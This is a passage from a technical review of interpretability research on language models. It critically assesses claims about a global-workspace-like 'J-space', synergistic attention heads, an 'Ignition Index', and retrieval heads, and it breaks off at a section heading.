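Nanda had expected something like the J-space before he read the paper, for reasons that don't involve a hub. A model processes "Michael Jordan" before it is clear which facts the later text will require, so its MLP layers retrieve many at the "Jordan" position, including "basketball" and "Chicago". Later positions can then use whichever facts are relevant. Many circuits may write "basketball" and many may read it, so it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads could have a private direction, which the J-lens might miss.

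On this account, hundreds of ordinary components could come to share a format without any of them controlling it. Nanda makes the related point that the J-lens finds the variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. He is also less convinced by the finer claims about the J-space's structure, and suspects some of them won't generalise to other models.

His team did find one case where the lens may show more than stored facts. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. Four of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean" or "this sentence", appeared in the J-space when the type of text was unclear. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem" did. When the researchers added text that clarified the meaning, the four tokens became much less common and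 the genre appeared earlier.

To test whether Qwen uses these representations, the team pushed its activations away from the four directions. In an example the team selected, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun, but the altered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Qwen also recognised puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often overall after the change. But the team hand-picked the six prompts, changing a single position had no effect, and removing the directions rather than pushing against them did very little. Strong steering can also damage a model in ways that look like a specific failure. If the finding holds up, the J-space would sometimes carry a signal about what processing to do next, which is closer to the coordinating role that workspace theory describes.

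### Whether the representations form one system

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote another of the commentaries. Most of them work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Butlin and colleagues think the term "global workspace" can suggest more than the experiments establish, though they don't object to it.

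The weakest claim they consider is that Claude has a *privileged set* of representations, which it can report and reason with. They think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a *privileged stream*, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure that workspace theory describes, including separate modules.

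The difference between a set and a stream is closely related to the question of whether a few components control access to information. Butlin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately unrealistic example, in which some representations are accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing. The two groups might use different mechanisms and hardly affect each other. The J-lens would still find both groups, and each could have unusually wide influence for a different reason.

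They see three signs of something more unified, and find none of them decisive:

- The J-space seems to have a limited capacity. But researchers measure this by counting word directions, and that count may not match the number of concepts in use.
- Earlier contents affect later ones, as the steps of a calculation do. This shows influence from one step to the next, but a coherent stream would probably need everything currently in it to affect what enters.
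- Gurnee and colleagues report that some attention heads preferentially copy J-space content. Butlin and colleagues call this the right kind of evidence for a stream, but the scores that measure the copying are averages. A head could score well by copying only a fragment of the J-space, or by copying it imperfectly.

They would be more convinced by heads that carry most of the J-space with high fidelity, and they think someone may well find them. Finding them would strengthen the case for a shared mechanism, but would not show whether the rest of the model depends on those heads.

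The full workspace claim faces another difficulty because "broadcast to all modules" has no clear meaning in a model without modules. Claude may contain many overlapping, interacting circuits of varying complexity, some of which never receive anything from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of self-contained modules outside the J-space and cannot yet explain how information enters it.

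### Selecting what to see

The J-space work on Claude used text. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, a connector converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the question. Huang and Wang built lenses for all three parts and tested nine open-weight models, three each from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families.

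To test whether a question selects what the model makes accessible, they wrote three questions about each of 100 photographs. The three questions each described a different object by its colour, position or surroundings, without naming it. They then read the last position before the answer and ranked the names of the three objects. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer only if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions. If one conspicuous object ranked first for every question, the photograph would fail.

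Almost no photographs passed in the early layers of the language model. The success rate rose sharply in the middle layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace, but rose much less when they replaced the photograph with a grey rectangle. This control matters because the wording of some questions reveals the answer, as a question about a yellow fruit might. The general pattern appeared in all three model families, and larger models usually selected more reliably.

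The result shows that the question changes which object is easiest to read, but not that the other objects are excluded. The requested object is also the answer, so its name should become more readable as the model prepares to say it. In one example that avoids this problem, a picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. Asking for the left object made "blue" more readable as well as "cup", although the question wasn't about colour. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and Wang estimated the boundaries of the workspace partly from how readable concepts were at each layer. Some rise in readability within those boundaries therefore follows from how they were estimated.

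### One flag, seven questions

Huang and Wang tested whether several computations use the same visual concept. They showed a model a national flag and asked for the country's name, capital, continent, currency code, three-letter code, internet domain or calling code. They then changed the model's representation of the country and checked whether each answer changed to match.

Huang and Wang found that swapping two single-word directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Claude, was often too weak. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a Canadian flag, swapping "Canada" for "Australia" changed the country it named, but it still gave the capital as Ottawa. Huang and Wang therefore represented each country with a set of up to 35 word directions, chosen one at a time to match whatever distinguished that country's activations from those of other countries. The set for Canada included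 "maple" and "Canadian". They then ran the model on the Australian flag, took the part of its activations that lay along both countries' directions, and wrote it into the run on the Canadian flag. With 25 directions per country, the model's answer for the capital changed to Canberra.

Across 51 pairs of countries, the larger sets redirected most answers, though calling codes changed less reliably. When the researchers replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the model gave Tunis as the capital and TND as the currency code, but its answers for the internet domain and calling code changed to wrong values. Replacing the model's whole state at the same points produced the right answer every time.

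It looks like many different computations use the same representation of the country, but the inserted values could also have contained part of the answer. They came from a run in which the model was answering *the same question* about the other flag, and the researchers inserted them at every layer of the language model. By the later layers of that run, the model had probably worked out the answer. Huang and Wang excluded the answer words when choosing directions, but word directions overlap, so this may not have removed the answer completely. The edit in Claude used the same two word directions for every question, which makes it a cleaner test of recombination.

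Huang and Wang tested separately whether the country representation is sufficient for the answer and whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, they gave the model a grey image, which left it unable to name the capital, and inserted only the country's part of the activations from the original run with the flag. With 35 directions, this recovered about 85% of the correct answers. To test necessity, they kept the flag and replaced the same part of the activations with its values from the grey image. The model usually still answered correctly. The representation was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

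This representation can deliver the information, but it usually isn't a bottleneck, because blocking it doesn't stop the flow. Either the information has other routes to the answer, or the chosen directions miss part of how the model represents the country. Across all three families, larger models depended less on the representation than smaller ones. A hub that matters less as models grow would be a poor place to control them, though nine models are too few to establish a trend. Huang and Wang also say they haven't identified the mechanism that distributes the information, so these experiments don't single out any component.

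### Other tests of the J-space

Huang and Wang also summarise several other studies that used the J-lens on models other than Claude. One, by Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis, partly contradicts the idea that the J-space is privileged. They compared runs in which Llama and Qwen models accepted an answer supplied to them with runs in which the models didn't. Swapping the J-space part of the activations between the two kinds of run left the acceptance rate unchanged, while swapping the remainder lowered it. In Claude, the remainder had much less influence than the J-space on reports and two-step reasoning. The tasks differed, and the lens could miss "trust this answer" because it may not correspond to any single word, but something outside the J-space still affected what the Llama and Qwen models did with information.

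Another study, by Nika Zahedi, Fangyi Zhu and Anna Wu, used questions that name a city and require the model to work out its state or country before giving the capital. The state or country was equally readable at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often than swapping it at the end.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on animal conditioning. According to the workspace account, animals can learn to link two stimuli without conscious access if the stimuli overlap in time, but need conscious access if there is a gap of a second or two between them. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested an equivalent test for Claude, using word sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" would always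 end with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the theory, but longer gaps may also make the task harder, and any damage to the model could impair performance more on hard tasks.

### Ignition

Workspace theory also predicts how information should enter the workspace. In the brain, activity from a weak stimulus soon dies away, but once the stimulus is strong enough, the activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads across many regions. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. It is marked by a sharp threshold, where a small increase in the stimulus causes a disproportionately large change in the response.

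Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude for a threshold by mixing the input vectors of two countries in different proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activations reflected the mixture. From about 38% of the network's depth, the activations switched sharply from representing one country to representing the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for this kind of evidence in their first draft, say that the J-space in later layers represents one of the two countries in an all-or-none way.

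This test is the closest match to the brain experiments so far, because it varies the input and looks for a threshold in the response. But many ordinary mechanisms could produce a threshold. A half-French, half-Chinese vector never occurs in training, and a network that has learned to recognise each country may settle on the nearer one, as any good classifier would. The switch between countries therefore doesn't require a hub or a broadcast. It also happens without the self-amplifying loops that cause ignition in the brain.

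The 38% figure is also uncertain because Claude's J-lens lists become readable at that same depth, and the lens may work badly before it. In August 2026, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda introduced a modified version called the R-lens. Huang and Wang report that it can reveal some intermediate concepts at earlier layers, so a better lens could move the apparent start of the workspace.

In their original proposal, Dehaene and Naccache suggested a stricter test, which presents a stimulus exactly at the threshold many times to see whether the responses split into two groups with few in between. In people, the same stimulus can produce either response because brain activity varies from moment to moment. A transformer computes essentially the same activations every time it is given identical input, so researchers would have to introduce the variation, for example by changing the surrounding sentence.

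### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured abruptness across layers in 12 models. At each layer, Rahbar trained a linear probe, a simple separate classifier that tries to read a linguistic property from the residual stream, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Plotting the probe's accuracy against depth gives a curve, to which Rahbar fitted an S-shaped function:

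$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is depth, $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accuracy, and $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise. The slope $\beta$ is the Ignition Index, and a large value means the property becomes readable abruptly. Rahbar repeated this for seven tasks and six levels of signal strength, which he varied by hiding some input tokens.

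The index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention. When he shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, the average across models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real structure in the text.

The problem is whether a curve with so few points can support slopes this steep. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over a distance of $4.39/\beta$. The paper isn't consistent about whether depth is in layers or in fractions of the network. If it is in layers, a slope of 130 means that the whole rise takes about 0.03 of a layer. Fractions are more generous, and give these widths:

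| Model | Layers | Average index | Implied width of the rise, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 104.7 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 175.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 204.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 135.3 | 1.6 |
| Mamba 1.4B (state-space) | 48 | 111.5 | 1.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B (state-space) | 64 | 78.9 | 3.6 |

Even on this reading, the rise takes less than one layer in seven of the nine standard transformers. Accuracy was measured only at whole layers, so if it is low at one layer and high at the next, a slope of 200 fits the data about as well as a slope of 2,000. The index can show that the rise was fast, but its exact value means little. Both state-space models have far more layers than most of the transformers, so some of the gap between the two types could come from how finely each curve was sampled.

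Rahbar capped the slope at 300, and 23% of the fits reached the cap. Many of these came from heavily masked input, where the probe did little better than chance and its accuracy hardly rose. Without the capped fits, the averages fall to 77.2 and 36.4, a ratio of about two to one. Some of the remaining fits are still too steep to measure. The published averages are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 68.7 is lower than the index of either state-space model on its own, and pooling the same fits differently couldn't produce that.

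Several of Rahbar's advance predictions failed. The index didn't rise steadily with model size. It peaked at 1.4 billion parameters in the Pythia family, and the larger Gemma 2 model scored lower than the smaller one. The index didn't rise steadily with signal strength either, and some models had their steepest curves when much of the input was hidden. The second failure matters more for ignition because the brain's threshold is a response to stimulus strength. Rahbar's curve uses depth instead of stimulus strength, so an abrupt rise shows where in the network a property becomes readable but doesn't directly show how strong the input must be.

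A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The researcher trains the probe on labeled examples, and it will learn any pattern that separates the labels, even one that no later layer uses. Rahbar acknowledges this and suggests removing the readable information at the point of transition, then measuring what changes downstream. That experiment could show whether later computations depend on the information. To link the result to a small set of components, researchers would also have to identify which components put the information there.

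## The synergistic core: heads ranked by how they combine information

A January 2026 study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues starts from the components, unlike Rahbar's probes. They ranked models' attention heads by how each head's activity combines with that of the others. They reported that the top-ranked heads form a "synergistic core" that is unusually important for reasoning. Rosas, who co-wrote the study, later described it with Riedl in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026).

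The idea of a synergistic core comes from neuroscience. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* reports that brain regions for sensing and movement mostly duplicate each other's information, while the networks behind complex thought combine theirs. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) connect this way of combining information to a workspace in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*. If language models have a similar core, it might be the small set of components that the rest of the model relies on.

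### Synergy and redundancy

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both inputs are coin tosses, knowing only one of them doesn't help you predict the output, but knowing both lets you predict it perfectly. All the information about the output is in the combination, and information theorists call this synergy.

Redundancy is the opposite case, where each input alone already provides what both provide together. Information can also be unique to one input. With coin tosses, the three pure cases look like this:

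| How the output depends on the inputs | Bits from the first input alone | Bits from the second alone | Bits from both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 if the inputs differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Both inputs are the same toss, and the output repeats it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| It repeats the first input, and the second is a separate toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |

Real systems mix all three. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

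$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

The information from the first source alone, $I(X_1;Y)$, is $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and likewise for the second. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts themselves. A common rule sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. The equations then give

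$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \max\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

so synergy is whatever the pair provides beyond the better of the two sources.

### Ranking the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts of six kinds, from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a poem about a desert journey. The model generated 100 tokens in response. At each one, the researchers recorded a single number for every head: the length, or norm, of the vector that the head had gathered from earlier positions. In the notation used for attention heads above, this is

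$$a(h,t) = \Big\lVert \sum_j A_{t,j}\, W_V\, x_j \Big\rVert$$

For every pair of heads, they then measured how well the two numbers at one token predict the two numbers at the next. Both the sources and the target have two parts, so the four-way split applies twice. The method for this case, integrated information decomposition, therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 terms, of which the researchers used two.

Synergy between two heads can persist from token to token. Suppose each head switches between strong and weak output at random, except that if the two match at one token, they also match at the next, and if they differ, they keep differing. Whether they will match next can be predicted from both heads together, while one head alone gives no information about what comes next. Redundancy can also persist, as when two heads are always strong or weak together and stay that way from token to token.

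Each head's synergy and redundancy are averages over all the pairs it belongs to. The researchers ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,280 heads, a head that ranks 900th from the bottom for synergy and 100th from the bottom for redundancy scores 800. Such a ranking always has a top quarter, however small the differences between heads. It also covers only interactions between pairs, as Riedl and Rosas point out, because a full decomposition becomes intractable at about six components.

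The norm discards the content a head copies. If a head copies "France" in one case and "Spain" in another, the two vectors may have the same length, and the method then records no difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. It is a serious one for finding a hub, because a hub must carry content that varies with the input. The norm also leaves out $W_O$, so a head with a large norm may write very little to the residual stream.

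Another problem is that the study treats each generated token as one time step. A head in layer 10 can affect a head in layer 20 while the model is still processing the same token, and the measure can't track that transfer.

### When unconnected heads look synergistic

A high score might not mean that two heads combine information. Suppose two heads are independent, and each repeats its own previous value, which is either strong or weak. Each head's present value provides 1 bit about the pair's next values, and both together provide 2 bits. Under the common rule, the redundancy is 1 bit and the synergy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, although the heads neither share nor combine any information.

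Riedl and Rosas acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they note that the rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They say the study used this rule, but its methods section gives an older one, which produces the same answer for these two heads. The 16-term method also needs a redundancy rule, so the same doubt applies to it.

Noise affects the scores too. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, analyse a target that is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. With a noise variance of 1, their formulas give 0.78 nats of synergy and 0.61 of redundancy. With a variance of 100, they give 0.02 of synergy and 0.05 of redundancy. The added noise changes the system from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant, although the sources still affect the target in exactly the same way. Dividing by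 the total information doesn't fix this, because synergy and redundancy don't grow in proportion to it.

So one head might rank as more synergistic than another only because its norm is easier to predict. Liardi and colleagues propose correcting for this by comparing each result with those of random systems that have the same total information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention such a correction when they describe their method.

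### Synergy in the middle layers

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Heads in the middle layers ranked high for synergy, and heads in the early and late layers ranked high for redundancy. DeepSeek V2 Lite also showed this pattern, though the researchers ranked its experts instead of its heads. An expert is one of several alternative MLPs in a layer, and the model sends each token through only a few of them.

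Training produces the pattern. Randomly initialised networks don't have it, and neither did Pythia-1B, a small open model, early in its training, so the architecture alone can't be the cause.

No outside group appears to have repeated the full analysis, but one study using a different measure found a consistent result in the first layer. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older language model. Groups of three heads there shared less information than their pairs would suggest, which indicates redundancy. The study didn't cover the middle layers, so it can't confirm a peak there.

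Concepts also become readable in Claude's J-space in the middle layers, but the two findings don't necessarily have the same cause, because a lot happens in those layers of a language model.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the heads as a network in which pairwise synergy sets the strength of each link. They found that it had high global efficiency, a measure of how short the routes between heads are:

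$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of heads and $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest route between heads $i$ and $j$. Airline networks with a hub score well on this measure because most journeys take only two flights. The redundancy network was more modular, meaning it divided into separate clusters.

The comparison with airlines is misleading, though, because these links are statistical. A link between two heads means that their norms jointly predict something, not that information travels between them. The method might even count a real broadcast as redundancy rather than synergy, because if one head sent the same message to 50 others and they responded alike, their activity would become more similar. The measure is better suited to finding heads that combine different messages, which is closer to what receivers do in workspace theory than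 to what a hub does.

### Switching the core off

The interventions give better evidence that the core matters. In one, the researchers switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with switching them off in random order. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ is the intact model's distribution over possible next tokens and $q$ is the damaged model's. They averaged this over the response. Both versions of the model read the text that the intact one had written, so an early mistake couldn't grow into a larger one.

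Removing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them at random. The larger change doesn't show that the model performed worse or lost any particular information. General disruption could explain it, as it could for the heads that Huang zeroed in GPT-2.

A second test measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers added noise to the 25% of heads with the highest scores, which reduced accuracy disproportionately. Riedl and Rosas describe the effect on complex tasks as larger than that of ablating redundant heads.

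That comparison rules out the idea that any quarter of the heads would give the same result, but a quarter isn't a small set. In a model with 1,280 heads, it is 320. Such a large group could matter because it contains a dozen vital heads, or because each of the 320 matters slightly more than average. Testing the top 1%, then the top 5%, against matched controls would help to distinguish these possibilities.

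### Training half of the heads

If the core has a special role, training it alone might improve a model more than training other heads. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the better attempts. They updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, only the most redundant heads, or only a random subset. They ran each condition five times for 5,000 steps, with eight attempts per step.

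Training the synergistic heads produced the highest scores on MATH. The average score was higher than with random heads by about 1.4 times the typical spread within groups (Hedges' *g*), and higher than with redundant heads by 5.0 times. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given solutions, the choice of heads made no difference.

The *g* of 5.0 compares the gain in accuracy only with the variation between repeated runs, so a small gain can produce a large *g* if the runs vary little. The comparison with random heads is more useful but less certain. With five runs per group, a rough 95% interval around its *g* of 1.4 extends from just above zero to almost 3. The researchers also selected the best of six checkpoints from each run using the same benchmark they reported, which tends to inflate every score.

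Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the contrast with supervised fine-tuning as a sign that synergy supports generalisation, since other work suggests that reinforcement learning generalises while imitation encourages memorisation. They may be right, but half of a model's heads can hardly be a bottleneck, and the experiment shows where training is effective rather than where information passes.

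### The missing control for depth

The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the redundant ones are mostly at the two ends, and a random set is spread over all layers. If the middle layers had any advantage, the three groups would fall in the order that the training experiment found, even if synergy had no effect. The researchers describe their controls as random and don't mention drawing them from the same layers.

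Several studies suggest that middle layers do have such an advantage in reinforcement learning:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examined a 64-layer model that reinforcement learning had trained to write code. The weights had changed by similar amounts in nearly every layer. But when the researchers moved layers between two versions of the model, the first and last 16 had almost no effect, and the middle 32 carried the whole change in behaviour.
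- *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO reorganised mainly the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a close relative of the model in the synergy study.
- In models that also process images, the important region was later. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that freezing the late layers during training removed the gains.

This could happen if some layers respond more to training than others. *Label-free steering* (2026) trained nine layers of a model separately, adjusting 3,584 parameters in each. Before training, it measured how much of the learning signal those parameters could use. This measurement predicted the ranking of the final accuracies, with a correlation of 0.917. Training two sets of the same size can therefore improve accuracy by different amounts, even if neither contains a hub.

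The null result under supervised fine-tuning counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that middle layers are easier to train by any method. However, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that updating only the middle layers beat LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, by up to 10.2% on school maths problems. The methods and models differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. An advantage specific to reinforcement learning would fit both halves of the synergy experiment.

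The analysis also omits ordinary MLP layers, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) finds that the updates related to reasoning are concentrated in the MLPs of the middle layers, so MLPs near the heads in the core may do much of the computation involved in reasoning.

A better control would compare synergistic and redundant heads *within* each layer, but that is hard when the core contains half of the heads. If 24 of a layer's 32 heads are in the core, only eight remain for comparison. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) had the same problem when it ablated a "community" of heads identified from the weights, because in layers where most heads belonged to the community, too few were left to serve as controls. A smaller core would be easier to test and a better candidate for a hub.

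### Measuring synergy by removing heads

Researchers can also define synergy by how heads affect the model's answer. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten GPT-2 heads that help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It measured the effect of ablating each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible subsets of these heads. Two heads interact if removing both has an effect that removing each one separately doesn't predict.

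The strongest synergy was between heads that detect repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name, in this case "John". Their synergy score was 0.383 and their redundancy score was 0.003. In other pairs, the heads could substitute for each other. Three heads had little effect when the researchers removed them one at a time but clearly contributed in pairs, so a search that tests heads individually would have missed them.

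This kind of synergy is better evidence of how heads cooperate than a correlation between norms, because it comes from interventions and concerns a particular answer. However, it covers only one task, and the number of subsets doubles with each added head. Twenty heads have more than a million subsets, so the method can test a small candidate set but can't search a large model for one.

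## Retrieval heads: finding facts in a long context

Finding important heads is easier when researchers know exactly which words in the input the model needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, knew which words these were because they hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long stretch of unrelated text, the "haystack", and asked a question that only the needle answered. One needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers recorded which heads attended to the needle while the model repeated it, and called the ones that did so regularly *retrieval heads*.

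### Scoring heads by what they copy

At each step of its answer, the model writes one token, and every head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues say that a head copies a token if it gives the most attention to a token in the needle and the model is writing that same token. The head's score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

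Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies 6 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score.

A head counts as a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1. In models from four families, 3–6% of heads met this threshold, 45–73% scored zero, and the other 25–52% copied something but scored too low to count. The threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would count more heads. The strongest retrieval heads responded in every test, including 12 heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 36 in a Yi model. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich".

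Further training hardly changed the set of retrieval heads. When developers adapted a model to longer texts or to chat, its heads' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the original model's. These correlations don't show that the set is also stable across tasks.

### Removing retrieval heads

Switching off the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. With only the strongest heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. With more heads off, the model gave a fluent but made-up answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Retrieval seems to be spread across these heads rather than dependent on any single one.

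Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on other tasks. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads reduced the score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report, while random heads made no significant difference. They also used three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with and without written working:

| How the model answers | Retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
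|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Little effect | Little effect |
| After writing out its reasoning | Large drop | Much smaller effect |

Their explanation is that immediate answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the weights, while written reasoning keeps referring back to the question and to earlier steps. Without the heads, the model missed important details in the question. The explanation is plausible, but a small model that must answer maths problems immediately probably gets few right even with the heads intact, so its score can't fall much. Written reasoning also gives a damaged model many more tokens in which to make a mistake.

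The random heads came from anywhere in the network, not from the same layers as the retrieval heads. *SEAL* (2025) removed heads one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model that had to find numbers in a long text. Removing a single head could raise or lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more, so some heads were making retrieval worse.

### When the model has to infer the answer

The copying score works badly when the answer isn't a repetition of the needle. Suppose the needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" into the residual stream. This helps retrieve the answer, but the copying score doesn't count it because the head attended to a different token from the one the model is writing.

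Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied this problem with NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions. The best head's copying score fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Their alternative, Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures what a head writes as well as where it attends:

$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y^\top A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

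The part after $u_y^\top$ is what the head takes from position $j$ and writes at position $t$. $u_y$ is the row of $W_U$ for the correct answer token $y$, so $\phi_{t,j}$ measures how much the head directly raises that token's score by reading position $j$. In an illustration from the paper, one head gives 30% of its attention to "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about 0. Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" only 8% of its attention but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. An attention-based method would pick the first head, while Logit-Contribution Scoring picks the second.

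Some heads raise the score of a common word wherever they read. To discount this, the method subtracts what a typical stretch of haystack of the same length contributes:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the length of the whole text. In another illustration from the paper, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve average haystack tokens therefore contribute 0.23, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The head's final score is the average over all answer tokens in the tests that the model passes.

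Such a head relays the answer, although Gema and colleagues describe it as transforming what it reads into the answer. Only this text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and a head's weights are the same for every text, so some earlier component must already have written "Yuki" into the stream at "Eiffel Tower". The head finds that position and passes the name on, though finding it may depend on stored information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

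*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes a similar division of labour. In a list of items and numbers, a "gather" head collects "scallops" and "50" at the line break after them. When the model later needs the number for scallops, an "aggregate" head finds that line break and retrieves the number from it.

### Disabling the top 50 heads

Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average query. The head still wrote to the residual stream, but it attended roughly evenly to the whole text instead of selecting particular parts.

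In Qwen3-8B, 50 heads are about 4% of the total. The table shows how closely the model's answers on NoLiMa matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score on the ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

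Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The copying score identifies heads that matter, but far fewer of those needed for NoLiMa.

Disabling the same 50 heads also lowered accuracy on two benchmarks that were not used to select them. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, it fell from 0.62 to 0.20. A typical BABILong question asks where the football is after Daniel picks it up and walks to the kitchen, in a story that mentions many people and rooms. Disabling 50 random heads changed accuracy on either benchmark by at most 0.05.

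Disabling 50 heads brought the NoLiMa score to about 0.1 or lower in all of the other five models. But across all six models and both extra benchmarks, Logit-Contribution Scoring found the heads that mattered most in only 6 of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, heads with high copying scores mattered more in both Gemma 3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling those heads slightly improved accuracy in three models.

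Measuring what a head writes doesn't always help identify the important heads. Gema and colleagues tested a version of their score that used only attention but made the same comparison between needle and haystack. It was weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the model's score was still 0.148 with 50 heads disabled. It was much better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method.

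### Whether the score finds what it assumes

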